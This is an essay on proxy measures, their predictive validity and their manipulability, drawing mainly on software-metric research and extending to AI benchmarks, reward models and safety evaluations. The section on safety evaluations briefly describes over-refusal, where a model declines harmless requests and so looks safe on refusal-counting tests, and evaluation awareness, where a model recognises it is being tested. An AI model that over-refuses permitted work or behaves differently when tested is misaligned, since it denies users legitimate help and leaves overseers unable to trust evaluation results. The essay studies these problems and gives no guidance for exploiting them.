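# Predictive validity and manipulability as tests of proxy measures, from software quality to AI safety evaluations

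## Proxy measures and the two questions asked of them

A proxy measure is a number or grade that people use in place of a property they cannot easily observe, which is called the measure's target. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) lists some familiar ones: clicks stand in for what readers like, pupils' test scores for how well a teacher teaches, and arrests for crime. In software, as the software writer Hillel Wayne explains in *Goodhart's Law in Software Engineering*, nobody can measure a program's reliability directly. People can instead count the open reports in a bug tracker, since fewer open reports roughly means a more reliable program.

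The count of lines of code is one of the oldest proxies in programming. It dates from the years when programmers punched their instructions onto cards, usually one line to a card, so a manager could see how much a programmer had produced. Counting takes only a small script and no judgement. Managers use the count as a stand-in for what they want to know, such as how many months a project will need, how much a programmer got done in a week, or how many defects the finished program will contain. It may work well for one of these and badly for another, so anyone judging a measure has to specify the target.

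### Forecasting the target and acting on the measure

People ask whether a proxy measure predicts its target, and what happens to the target when someone acts to change the measure. Software engineers have separate names for these two requirements when they validate a measure of code. The distinction also applies to AI systems, whose developers use scores both to predict and to shape how a system behaves.

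The forecasting question is about predictive validity, which is how accurately the measure forecasts the target in cases where someone observes the target separately. To find it for lines of code and effort, a researcher would count the lines in finished projects, look up the hours spent on each and see how closely the two correlate. Longer programs generally take longer to write, and cost-estimation models such as Barry Boehm's COCOMO use the line count as an input. The forecast is coarse, however. A program of 100,000 lines almost certainly took more work than one of 10,000, but the difference between 20,000 and 21,000 lines is weak evidence of a difference in effort.

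Observing the target separately is harder than it sounds. Thomas and Uminsky describe an attempt to find which entries in a patient's medical record best predict a later stroke. Among the strongest predictors were accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, none of which makes sense as a risk factor. The researchers had billing codes for strokes, not direct observations, and a patient gets a code only by seeing a doctor and getting the right tests. Their model was therefore predicting one proxy from several others, and had largely picked out people who use a lot of health care.

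Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which a measure captures all of an abstract property and nothing else. Predictive validity requires only that the score forecast an outcome. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with an AI system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its score is reasonable evidence that it will also answer textbook linear algebra questions, which anyone can check. The same score is weak evidence that the system reasons like a human expert, since human reasoning also involves common sense and adaptability. Neither kind of validity establishes what happens when someone tries to manipulate the score.

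The question of manipulability is whether someone can change a measure without changing the target. If they can, the measure is exploitable. Suppose a company pays its programmers by the line. A loop that prints a greeting a hundred times fits on one line, but a programmer can spread it over four by putting each brace on its own line. This quadruples the line count without changing what the program does. Raising a score this way is gaming, even if the programmer just prefers a spacious layout and doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

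Apple encountered the weakness of line counts in 1982, when managers on its Lisa computer project asked programmers to report how many lines of code they wrote each week. Bill Atkinson had just rewritten part of the machine's drawing code so that it ran six times faster and used 2,000 fewer lines. He reported minus 2,000 lines for that week. The managers soon stopped asking him to fill in the form.

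Line count can serve as a proxy for the cost of maintaining a program, with a lower count as the better score. If a programmer replaces six pasted copies of the same fifty lines with one shared routine, the count falls and colleagues have less code to read and repair. The measure is usable for improvement because deliberately lowering it in this way also makes the program cheaper to maintain. It is also exploitable, because joining short lines into long ones lowers the count without reducing the cost of maintenance. A single measure can have both properties, depending on how people change it.

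The word "manipulable" is easy to misread because it has two meanings. It can mean that a measure is usable for improvement, which is a strength because people can improve the score and expect the target to improve too, or that the measure is exploitable, which is a fault.

The fault matters more under stronger optimisation pressure, which is how hard a process searches for high values of the measure, by selection, training or deliberate effort. Programmers who hear about their line counts once a year will hardly bother to inflate them. A program that tries thousands of rewrites and keeps whichever scores highest will find the layout trick without anyone having thought of it.

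### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement about acting on measures comes from monetary policy. In 1971 the British authorities moved from direct limits on bank lending towards control through interest rates. One argument for the change was that Bank of England economists, including Charles Goodhart, had found a stable statistical relationship between the money people hold, their incomes and interest rates. The relationship broke down within a couple of years for broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributed much of the breakdown to the change of regime itself, under which banks competed for deposits by offering better rates.

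Goodhart (1984) called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a paper he first gave in 1975. He generalised from it in Goodhart's law, which he later described as a jocular footnote: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..."

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular form in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern was drawing on Keith Hoskin, who had written nearly the same thing a year earlier. A "target" here is a score that people aim for, not the property the score is meant to measure.

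Goodhart's wording is a forecast that an observed relationship tends to weaken once people put pressure on it. Under Strathern's, which omits the "tend to", every measure that people aim at becomes a bad one. That is too strong as a general rule, since the programmer who removed the pasted code was aiming at a lower line count and improved the software. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, cite machine learning work that formally separates cases where optimising a proxy serves the intended goal from cases where it does harm. Wayne argues more strongly that even wholly honest pursuit of a metric damages the goal if people take it far enough. The two positions may be closer than they look, because removing duplicated code helps until no duplicates remain, and after that any further cut in the line count has to come from other code.

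Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, work out a simple case. A statistician fits a scoring formula, say for consumer credit, to honest historical data and publishes it. The people it will score next can alter their recorded characteristics at a cost, but doing so doesn't change their true characteristics or outcomes. Suppose a characteristic has weight *b* in the formula, and shifting it by an amount *a* costs *ca*²/2, where *c* sets how steeply the cost rises. The person gains *ba* in score and does best by choosing *a* = *b*/*c*. The score then rises by *b*²/*c* while the outcome stays the same. With *b* = 2 and *c* = 4, each person shifts the record by half a unit and gains one point. The formula fitted the historical data well but now predicts too high, and if costs are equal, the error is largest for the characteristics with the most weight.

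The popular version of the law leaves out the second half of the example. If everyone faces the same known costs, the statistician can subtract *b*²/*c* from every score and the forecast is as good as before. People still alter their records, because anyone who stopped would now score too low. So a measure can forecast the target even when everyone exploits it. The correction depends on knowing the costs, and Hennessy and Goodhart note that in related work, where people differ in ways the statistician cannot correct for, some bias remains.

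### Benchmarks, rewards and safety evaluations

An AI model such as a chatbot consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that are adjusted during training. Developers can seldom work out a model's abilities or habits from its parameters. *AILuminate* (2025), which introduces a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, cites the difficulty of directly inspecting internal mechanisms as a reason to test models from the outside.

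A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, which lets developers compare models with one another or with a reference point. People choose the tasks and the scoring rule, but the test usually runs automatically. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), developers often see benchmarks as cheap and quick, and may run them throughout a model's development to check its progress frequently.

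A benchmark can forecast poorly and also get worse with use. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) studied AI systems that answer a question and pick out the sentences supporting the answer. A public leaderboard ranked the systems by how closely their answers and chosen sentences matched those of human annotators. When crowdworkers judged the output of ten of these systems, their ratings correlated poorly with the automatic scores. The scores also became less informative the more researchers used them.

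In reinforcement learning, the model being trained produces an answer, a scoring procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This cycle repeats many times. In a programming task, the reward can come from an automatic check, such as whether the code passes a set of tests. Where no such check exists, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict human judgements, and use its predictions as the reward. The reward is then a proxy for human judgements, which are themselves a proxy for the quality of the answer.

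A safety evaluation is a test that developers or outside testers run to learn how safely an AI system will behave, or what harm it could do. One such test might count how often a model gives useful help with fraud, and another might check whether it can break into a simulated computer network. The target is what the system does with real users, outside the test. Evaluation awareness and over-refusal complicate these tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. Over-refusal is declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, which can make a model look safe on a test that counts only refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the methods for measuring the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI as "nascent".

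### Forecasting, deciding and training

How people use a score determines which of the two questions matters. Someone who only wants a forecast needs little beyond predictive validity. For example, a manager might estimate next year's schedule from line counts without telling the programmers. They could easily inflate this measure, but the forecast holds as long as they keep writing code as they did when the manager collected the data.

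Using a measure to make decisions about pay, release or regulation, rather than only to predict, gives people a reason to change the score. In the 2000s the English health service set targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Thomas and Uminsky report that some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency room, kept patients queuing in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures showed 90% of patients being seen in under four hours, but 69% of patients surveyed said they had been. A measure used for decisions has to keep predicting the target after the people concerned have responded to it, so anyone relying on it must ask how easily it can be exploited, and by whom.

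Pressure on a score can also be downward. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. Developers of models in the high-risk class have many more obligations, so a developer stands to gain from a low score. Some decisions also require more of a measure than others. A release test only has to sort safe systems from unsafe ones, but an employer who pays a bonus hopes for better work, so the measure behind the bonus must be usable for improving that work.

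Thomas and Uminsky observe that training a deep learning model means, by definition, finding parameters that reduce a numerical loss, so the measure is a target from the start. A good forecasting record does not show that such a measure is suitable for training. The trainer needs to know that the measure can be used to improve the model, and that a search as intensive as training will not find ways to exploit it. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that if the measure misses the ability developers care about, further training may amount to "teaching to the test".

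The uses also overlap. A team that trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the best benchmark score has put optimisation pressure on the benchmark without using it as a reward. A held-out evaluation is one that developers use neither in training nor to choose between training runs. Keeping an evaluation held out takes some discipline, because a developer who dislikes the result, adjusts the training and picks the run that scores better has begun to select on it.

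## How software engineers decide whether a code measure is valid

Software engineers usually call a proxy measure of code a "metric" and use "validation" to mean showing that a metric is fit for use. Researchers have argued for decades about what validation should involve. Most of their tests compare the metric with some record of software quality, so they test predictive validity. A few tests deal with what happens when a programmer changes the metric's value, and these have received much less attention.

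### Comparing a measure with recorded quality

The engineering body IEEE (1998) set out one method of validation in its Standard 1061, much of which is reproduced on the lecture page *Software Quality Metrics*. The standard uses the term "quality factor" for an attribute that developers want to assess, such as reliability. A number represents the factor directly. For reliability, this could be mean time to failure, the average time a program runs before it fails. Developers often cannot get that number until the program is in use, so they want an earlier measure, taken from the design or the code, that forecasts it.

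The standard has six criteria for such a measure, and each organisation sets its own pass marks. All the examples below except the last come from the standard. They compare mean time to failure with a code complexity score, where lower is better.

| Criterion | What the measure must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Have a strong straight-line relationship with the quality factor | Complexity accounts for 81% of the variation in reliability, and the pass mark is 70% |
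| Consistency | Rank pieces of software in the same order as the quality factor does | Components that run for 1,500, 1,000 and 800 hours before failing score 3, 5 and 7 |
| Tracking | Move in the right direction when quality changes over time | A component's time to failure rises from 1,000 to 1,500 hours and its score falls from 8 to 6 |
| Predictability | Forecast the later value within a set error | The forecast is 1,200 hours and the result is 1,000, an error of 20% where the limit is 25% |
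| Discriminative power | Separate good components from bad ones | Components scoring above 10 fail in under 1,000 hours, and the others last at least that long |
| Reliability | Pass the other five tests in a set share of uses | The measure passes on nine projects out of ten, and the organisation required eight |

Under the standard, passing one test does not make a measure valid for every use. If a measure passes only the tracking test, developers may use it only for tracking. But all six tests compare scores with recorded outcomes, and none covers what happens to reliability when a programmer tries to lower the complexity score.

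Tracking comes closest to testing whether lowering a complexity score improves reliability, because it concerns change over time. But it requires the score to fall when reliability improves, whereas a programmer who simplifies code to make it more reliable assumes the reverse, that reliability will improve when the score falls. Suppose a team repairs a fault by deleting a tangled routine. Reliability goes up and complexity goes down, so the measure has tracked the repair. The team could then lower the score for its longest function by splitting the function in two at an arbitrary point, without removing any faults.

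Under the standard, developers must nevertheless give each validated measure a value to reach during development and consider redesigning or scrapping components that miss it badly. As a safeguard, they must validate the measure in a stable environment, on a project similar to the one where they will apply it. The two projects should be similar in the engineers' skills, the kind of application, its size and the working environment. These criteria do not include whether programmers on either project were trying to reach a particular score, but Goodhart's experience with British monetary policy suggests that they should.

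Coupling is how heavily one part of a program depends on other parts. In *A Methodology for Validating Software Product Metrics*, El Emam (2000) writes that if a coupling measure is a good early indicator of how easy a program is to maintain, developers can minimise coupling "because we know that in doing so we are also increasing maintainability". The indicator alone does not establish that reducing coupling has this effect. El Emam does describe a possible mechanism, in which heavy coupling makes code harder to hold in mind and so leads to mistakes. But the methodology relies on regression, a statistical technique that estimates how the measure and the outcome vary together in existing components. Showing that reducing a component's coupling makes it easier to maintain would take an experiment, or much stronger assumptions.

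Another difficulty is that the standard treats a direct measure, such as mean time to failure, as valid and validates other measures against it. Kaner and Bond (2004), in *Software Engineering Metrics*, doubt that mean time to failure is direct at all. A word processor might rarely fail for a professional secretary and often fail for an occasional typist who uses it in odd ways, and the average describes neither person's experience. Passing all six tests may therefore show only that a code measure predicts another proxy, as happened with the billing codes for strokes.

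IEEE made the standard inactive in 2020, but its approach still appears to be in use. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2019), an international standard on measuring software quality that its publishers confirmed in 2025, has an annex on the validity of measures. The contents list from DIN, the German standards body, shows headings for correlation, keeping the same order over time and across products, predictive validity, and discrimination. These closely match five of IEEE's six criteria.

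### Criteria that concern acting on a measure

For *Software Metrics Validation Criteria*, Meneely, Smith and Williams (2010) looked for every criterion that researchers had proposed for validating a software measure. They screened 2,288 titles, read the abstracts and then the full texts of papers that seemed relevant, and checked the reference lists. They kept 20 papers, which contained 47 different criteria. Some criteria contradict one another, and the reviewers do not suggest that a measure should meet them all.

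They define predictability as predictive validity to an acceptable level of accuracy, and the acceptable level depends on the use. Eight of the 20 papers propose predictability.

Two papers propose actionability as a criterion. It requires only that a manager can use the measure to make an informed decision about the software, so despite its name it does not cover manipulability. For example, a manager could make a good decision by assigning an extra tester to a module with a high complexity score, even if telling the programmers to lower the score would be a bad one.

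Causal relationship validity, which two papers also support, is closer to being usable for improvement. It requires a properly designed and controlled experiment showing that the attribute the measure captures causes changes in quality. Meneely and colleagues give the example of a tool that perfectly detects where a program would crash by trying to use a missing value. Each warning marks a real fault, so repairing the faults prevents crashes. However, many such tools let programmers suppress a warning, which lowers the count without removing the fault. Programmers could therefore still exploit the measure, because the experiment shows only that repairing faults prevents crashes, not that every drop in the count does.

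Meneely and colleagues suggest that tracking can at least rule out causes. In their view, if fixing a fault leaves test coverage (the share of a program's code that its tests run) unchanged, then low coverage was not causing faults. This inference looks unsound because low coverage could have let the fault go unnoticed, and a programmer could then have fixed it without adding a test, leaving coverage unchanged. To learn whether coverage affects faults, a researcher would have to change the coverage.

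A measure has transformation invariance if it gives the same result for two programs that are written differently but mean the same to a compiler, the software that translates source code into a form the machine can run. Only one paper proposes this criterion. Researchers can easily test for it by rewriting a program without changing what it does and measuring it again. Line count fails the test because moving a brace can change the number of lines.

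This would prevent some kinds of gaming, but it doesn't suit every target. A measure of how much work a program does shouldn't depend on the program's layout or the names in it, but both matter to people who maintain the program. Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, counts the independent paths through a piece of code. For a simple function, the count is one more than the number of decisions. Meneely and colleagues point out that replacing clear variable names with obscure ones makes code harder to understand but doesn't change this count. A good measure of ease of maintenance would have to change in that case, and also when a programmer replaces six pasted copies of some code with one shared routine, even though the program still does the same thing.

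The non-exploitability criterion directly addresses manipulation. A measure meets it "if developers cannot manipulate a metric to obtain desired results". The reviewers' explanation covers only changes that leave the measured attribute as it was, such as padding code to look productive. The quoted definition is broader and, taken literally, would also rule out honest improvement, such as removing duplicated code to lower the line count.

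The criterion that a measure should resist gaming comes from a single paper, by Cavano and McCall in 1978, who called it "stability". Eight papers in the review cover predictability, but the difference is only a rough guide to researchers' interests, because the review excluded books and position papers and a few people wrote much of what remained. Norman Fenton wrote or co-wrote three of the eight papers, and Norman Schneidewind wrote two. Even so, Cavano and McCall's paper is one of the oldest in the review, and none of the other 19 took up gaming as a criterion.

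Meneely and colleagues use an invented story to show how the criteria work together. In it, a researcher named John proposes a measure, SuperM, that he hopes will help prevent security weaknesses in software. He explains in advance why it should be related to weaknesses found after release, shows that the two are statistically associated, and builds a model that predicts the weaknesses with acceptable accuracy. He then gives SuperM to a development team to guide its code inspections. On the first day he notices that developers can inflate the score by pasting in dead code, which the program never runs. John designs a replacement, SuperM2, to stop this. Another researcher, Jane, tests its predictions on several projects and finds that they hold on all but one.

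The order of events is realistic. John's statistical work could not have revealed the trick, because nobody had a reason to paste in dead code while he was collecting his data. Jane's study is also necessary, because SuperM2 is a different measure and John's results do not carry over to it. By the end, the characters know that SuperM2 predicts weaknesses on most projects and resists one form of gaming, but they never test the claim John started with, which was about preventing weaknesses. They still do not know whether a team that improves its SuperM2 score will write safer software.

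### Two views of what a measure is for

Meneely and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement about criteria to two views of what a measure is for. People who take the goal-driven view measure software to assess, predict and improve it. They accept a makeshift measure if it helps the project, even if the next project may need a different one. People who take the theory-driven view measure software to understand it. They think researchers should first define the attribute and show that the numbers represent it properly, and that a measure can be valid even if no manager could act on it. Many researchers take something from both views, sometimes in the same paper.

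*Methodology For Validating Software Metrics* (Schneidewind, 1992) takes a largely goal-driven approach. Its six criteria are nearly the same as IEEE's, and it links them to three uses of a measure: assessing, controlling and predicting quality. Other researchers objected that validating a predictive model is different from validating a measure, and that a valid measure may be inherently poor at predicting quality. They were arguing about whether statistical tests are enough to show that a measure means what people think it means. The debate mostly left out manipulation, even though one of the three uses was control, which is the use Goodhart's law applies to.

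The theory-driven view is useful here despite its little focus on practice. Its central requirement, the representation condition, is that relations between the numbers match relations between the things they measure. For example, if one program scores higher than another for complexity, it must be more complex. A measure that fully met this condition for its target could not be exploited, because any change in the score would reflect a change in the target.

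However, researchers can usually establish the condition only for some feature of the code. Tempero and Ralph (2026), in *Making Software Metrics Useful*, explain this with cyclomatic complexity. It is a good measure of the number of independent paths, but it fails as a measure of complexity because it's easy to find two functions where the one with the higher score looks simpler. Similarly, line count accurately represents the number of lines in a program, but that doesn't make it a valid way for a manager to judge effort.

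### Selecting measures for improving code

Nilson, Antinyan and Gren (2019) made manipulability a condition of validity in *Do internal software quality tools measure validated metrics?*, which examined whether the tools programmers use to measure code offer measures supported by research. They reviewed 292 papers that had tested a total of 30 measures. They first required a measure to correlate consistently with an external quality, such as few defects or ease of maintenance. Because they wanted to help programmers improve code, they also required that a programmer be able to manipulate the measure in order to influence that quality. They meant manipulation in the favourable sense, so the second requirement tests whether programmers can use a measure to improve their code.

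Twelve measures passed. Five are versions of "lack of cohesion", the degree to which functions grouped together in one part of a program (a class) work on unrelated data. The others include how many other classes a class depends on and how deeply the code nests one block inside another.

Lines of code and cyclomatic complexity are not among the twelve, though both correlate with defects and maintainability. Nilson and colleagues argue that lines are essential to writing code, so programmers can't reduce them in order to remove defects. They say only that programmers can't manipulate cyclomatic complexity significantly to improve code. A likely reason is that a task such as calculating income tax requires a certain number of decisions, however the program is arranged. Nilson and colleagues accept that line count can still be valid for estimating maintenance effort, and cyclomatic complexity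 for judging how easy code is to test.

The second test rests on reasoning; nobody lowered the twelve measures in real programs to see whether defects fell. Nilson and colleagues acknowledge that correlation is not causation and that other factors could explain the relationships they rely on. They still assume a causal effect, on the grounds that the list would be "a useful start for practitioners". That is a reasonable way to choose measures for an experiment, but weak support for telling a team to improve its scores.

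Their reasoning about line count is also a little too sweeping, since a program with pasted copies of code has lines it doesn't need. Once those are gone, the argument holds, because deleting lines the program needs will break it.

Line count therefore does badly in both senses of manipulability. It predicts defects fairly well, but programmers mostly cannot reduce defects by cutting lines, because the program needs its lines. When line count is used to measure effort, programmers can inflate it by padding the code.

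Passing the second test does not show that a measure is safe from gaming. One version of lack of cohesion counts the pairs of functions in a class that share no data and subtracts the pairs that share some, treating negative results as zero. Suppose a class has two functions that handle customers' addresses and two that handle printing. The two address functions share data, as do the two printing functions, but the other four pairs share none, so the score is 4 − 2 = 2. A programmer can split the class into one for addresses and one for printing, each of which scores zero and will probably be easier to understand. But the programmer can also get a score of zero by adding a dummy value that all four functions read, so that all six pairs share data, which leaves the class as muddled as before.

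Nilson and colleagues then checked whether programmers' tools provide the twelve measures. They found more than 130 tools and examined six. SonarQube offered 59 measures, but none of the twelve. A tool called Understand offered the most, six of the twelve among its 102 measures, and the other four tools had one or two each. These counts are approximate, because tools and research papers often use different names for the same measure. The researchers included SonarQube even though their rules required each tool to offer at least one of the twelve. They also say that each of the twelve measures has two or more papers supporting it, but one has only a single paper. Still, programmers who wanted to know which of SonarQube's 59 scores were worth improving would have got little help from this research.

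### Asking about side effects

Kaner and Bond recommend ten questions for anyone considering a measure. The first two concern its purpose and scope, for instance whether it covers one programmer's work or the whole company's. The next six cover the attribute, the instrument, and the scale and natural variability of each. The ninth is how the attribute relates to the measured value: if the attribute increases by 20%, how much should the measurement increase, and why?

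In their tenth question, on side effects, Kaner and Bond ask what happens if people change what they do to improve the measured result: "what impact are we going to have on the attribute?" They then ask whether raising the measurement by 20% would improve the attribute by 20%.

Of these criteria, this is the clearest statement of the manipulability test. It covers both meanings of the word, and it also allows for partial success, where a large rise in the score brings a small improvement, and for harm. Kaner and Bond borrow two terms for the bad outcomes from Robert Austin, who wrote about measurement in organisations. A measurement system causes distortion if it gives employees a reason to work on making the numbers look better instead of on the organisation's goals. It is dysfunctional if they provide less value than they would have without measurement. A programmer who spends an hour a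 week padding code is an example of distortion. If the padded code then wastes more of colleagues' time than the whole scheme gains, the scheme is dysfunctional.

Kaner and Bond imagine a lecturer who grades students by how close they sit to the front, to show that assigning numbers by a rule is not enough to measure something. The example also illustrates the difference between their last two questions. Suppose that keen students tend to sit at the front, so that the seating grade predicts exam results fairly well. The grade might then pass several of IEEE's tests, but a student who moves forward three rows gets a better grade without learning anything.

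Kaner and Bond provide no procedure for answering the tenth question, which is a practical weakness. Each of IEEE's criteria produces a figure that an organisation can compare with a pass mark. To answer the tenth question, someone has to foresee how people will respond to the measure, and in the SuperM story John did not foresee the dead code. Kaner and Bond do say that validation matters more when the stakes are higher, and that a rough measure may be good enough for friends who use it to coach one another.

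Tempero and Ralph argue that developers rarely use code measures to make decisions such as whether to restructure a class. They blame researchers for competing to find the single best measure of a complicated attribute. Instead, they recommend combining several measures that each capture one aspect of the attribute, as psychologists do. They would require anyone proposing a new measure to define what it measures, show that it meets the representation condition, argue that it should correlate with the broader attribute, and show that it correlates more strongly with other measures of that attribute than with measures of different attributes.

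Their article is an opinion column and includes no survey of developers, so it is limited evidence about what developers do. The four requirements leave out Kaner and Bond's tenth question. Combining measures could make gaming harder, since a programmer would have to change several scores at once. But the statistical techniques that Tempero and Ralph suggest combine measures according to how they vary together in existing code, and that pattern may change when programmers start trying to improve their scores.

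If developers seldom act on code measures, the measures are under little optimisation pressure, and exploitable ones may do little harm. But ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), a draft standard, lists measures of product quality chosen for their "practical value" and describes them as intended mainly for "quality assurance and improvement of products". A team that adopts them for improvement will be trying to change its scores, so it will need to answer the tenth question for each measure.

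## What happened when code measures were tested and used as targets

Before a team tries to lower its coupling score, it should find out whether coupling predicts anything that a line count doesn't. Long classes tend to depend on more of the program than short ones. They also tend to contain more faults, if only because there is more code to get wrong. Coupling would therefore correlate with faults even if it didn't cause them. Size is a confounder here because it is related to both coupling and faults.

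### Class size

El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel (1999; journal version 2001), in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics*, tested seven measures on 174 classes from a C++ telecommunications framework. The framework's developers had traced failures in the field to 192 faults in 70 of the classes. El Emam and colleagues estimated how each measure alone related to the odds that a class had a fault, then added the number of lines, which in effect compares classes of the same length.

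The table covers the five measures that showed some relationship with faults. Its last two columns give the number that multiplies the odds of a fault when a measure rises by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between classes. A value of 1 means no relationship.

| Measure | Correlation with line count | Odds multiplier, measure alone | Odds multiplier, allowing for size |
|---|---|---|---|
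| Weighted count of functions in the class | 0.88 | 1.74 | 0.80 |
| Coupling to other classes | 0.46 | 1.39 | 1.02 |
| Functions the class contains or calls | 0.88 | 1.84 | 0.73 |
| Lack of cohesion | 0.24 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| Functions added to those inherited | 0.86 | 1.98 | 0.97 |

About 40% of the classes contained a fault. For a class with that average risk, a typical rise in coupling raises the chance of a fault to 48% in the first calculation but only to 41% in the second. All the differences from 1 in the last column could be due to chance. Line count remained related to faults throughout, multiplying the odds by between 1.9 and 2.8.

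Four of the seven measures, including coupling and lack of cohesion, are among the twelve that Nilson and colleagues recommended for improving code. If coupling predicts faults mainly because it correlates with size, a team that reduces coupling without shrinking the program has little reason to expect fewer faults.

This result came from a single system, and El Emam and colleagues did not conclude that the measures are worthless everywhere. When they reanalysed another team's data on 32 classes, six design measures still predicted defects after they controlled for size. They also noted that guidelines for programmers need evidence of causation, which neither dataset could provide.

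Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, objected that a confounder has to come before the measure in the chain of causes. Developers can often measure coupling from a design, before there are any lines to count. If heavy coupling makes classes longer, and longer classes have more faults, then size is part of how coupling causes faults, and controlling for it would hide a real effect. *How Scale Affects Structure in Java Programs* (2015) adds that programmers usually need more lines to increase coupling, so it makes little sense to ask what more coupling would do at a fixed length.

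A step of this kind is called a mediator. In *Does class size matter?*, Tahir, Bennin and colleagues (2021) looked for mediation by size in 23 systems, again with seven measures, and found it consistently only for coupling. For the other measures it appeared in only some systems, so they advise developers to check their own data. Their analysis cannot settle Evanco's objection, because a confounder and a mediator can produce the same pattern in the data. To settle it, someone would have to change the coupling and measure the effect on faults.

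Researchers also disagree about whether code measures capture anything stable besides size. Lalouche (2017) statistically reduced a large set of measures to a few components, and only the component for size stayed consistent across projects, or even across versions of the same project. Arif, Kuutila and Ralph (2026), in *Assessing the Construct Validity of Object-Oriented, Class-Level Code Quality Metrics*, got a more favourable result. They derived groups of measures from one large Java project and checked them on 22 others. Twenty-four measures formed six consistent groups, including size, cohesion and two kinds of coupling. They had dropped twenty other measures, ten of which fitted no known aspect of quality. Their result shows that the 24 measures capture more than size, but they did not test whether the groups predict faults.

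The best case for code measures as predictors comes from individual functions. Chowdhury, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Debate*, followed about 730,000 Java functions in 47 open-source projects and recorded how often and how much developers later changed them. Many earlier researchers had allowed for size by dividing a score by the number of lines. Chowdhury and colleagues showed that this doesn't work. A three-line function with no decisions has a cyclomatic complexity of 1, or 33 per hundred lines, so very short functions look more complex than they are.

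They instead forecast changes from size alone, added one measure at a time, and checked whether the forecast improved. All seven measures they tried improved it. A readability score, for example, improved the fit for the number of revisions by at least 10% in more than 80% of projects. These gains are relative, so if size alone explained 10% of the variation, a 10% improvement would bring that to 11%. But the readability score did badly on functions longer than 32 lines. Its inventors had built it from snippets of at most 11 lines, and it rates nearly all long functions as equally unreadable.

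Researchers still sometimes mistake an effect of size for an effect of something else. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) describes an analysis in which lines with more varied text seemed to go unchanged for longer. Longer lines have room for more different characters, and length alone accounted for 75% of the differences in variety. Once the analysis included length, variety had no effect.

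### Test coverage

Test coverage is more often a formal requirement than coupling is. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, requires a demanding form of coverage for some airborne software. The effect of coverage is also hard to separate from that of size, because a larger collection of tests (a test suite) usually runs more of the code and finds more faults.

For *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Inozemtseva and Holmes generated 31,000 test suites for five Java programs and measured each suite's coverage and the share of planted faults it detected. Across suites of all sizes, the correlation was moderate to high, but among suites with the same number of tests, it was typically low to moderate. Stricter kinds of coverage were no more informative. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding untested code but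 that developers should not treat it as a quality target. Never Work in Theory's 2021 summary of the paper attributes most of the predictive value to the number of tests.

Differences in the number of tests can make coverage look like a better predictor of fault detection than it is. Suppose that suites of 10 tests run about 20% of a program and catch 15% of the planted faults, while suites of 500 run about 70% and catch 60%. A plot of all the suites would show a strong relationship between coverage and faults caught. Among the suites of 500, however, coverage might vary only between 68% and 72%, and differences that small are little help in predicting which suite will catch more faults.

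One objection to controlling for size is that fixing the number of tests removes most of the variation in coverage, which weakens the correlation whether or not coverage matters. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) argue that suite size is not a confounder and that researchers should not hold it constant artificially. Developers who aim for higher coverage write more tests, so the extra tests are part of how coverage works, much as extra lines may be part of how coupling works. Chowdhury and colleagues recount that two earlier studies had controlled for suite size in different ways and reached different conclusions.

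Chen and colleagues propose examining particular faults instead. For each fault, a researcher estimates how likely a test is to expose it if the test meets a coverage goal, such as running a certain line. If nearly every test that runs the line fails, coverage is a good predictor of whether a suite will find that fault. But if only unusual inputs cause a failure, a suite can run the line many times and still miss the fault.

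The answer also depends on what a developer is comparing. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) points out that developers seldom choose between suites for one program. They have one suite and want to know whether it is good enough. Across a large set of open-source projects, the simplest kind of coverage, the share of statements run, best predicted how many planted faults a suite would detect. This result and Inozemtseva and Holmes's can both be right, because coverage may separate well-tested projects from badly tested ones and still rank equally large suites for the same program poorly.

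None of this research involved developers trying to raise their coverage, which is easy to do without checking any results. Suppose a function calculates tax at 20% on incomes up to 50,000 and 40% on anything above. Two tests, one with an income of 30,000 and one with 80,000, run every line between them, so coverage is 100%. But if neither test compares the answer with the correct tax, both will pass even if the programmer has swapped the two rates. They will catch only faults that crash the program. Deleting every such comparison from a test suite would leave its coverage unchanged.

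### Mutation score

The mutation score, the share of planted faults that a suite detects, is much harder to raise this way. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, such as 41% instead of 40%. It runs the tests on every copy and counts the fault as detected if at least one test fails. The two tax tests that check nothing would pass on nearly every copy, so their mutation score would be close to zero.

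A developer can still exploit the score by running the program, recording whatever it returns and writing tests that check for exactly those results. If the upper rate is 45% by mistake, the tests will check for 45%. They will detect the planted changes and earn a high score, but they will fail when someone corrects the mistake. Such tests do protect against accidental changes later, so whether this counts as gaming depends on whether the goal is to find future faults or present ones.

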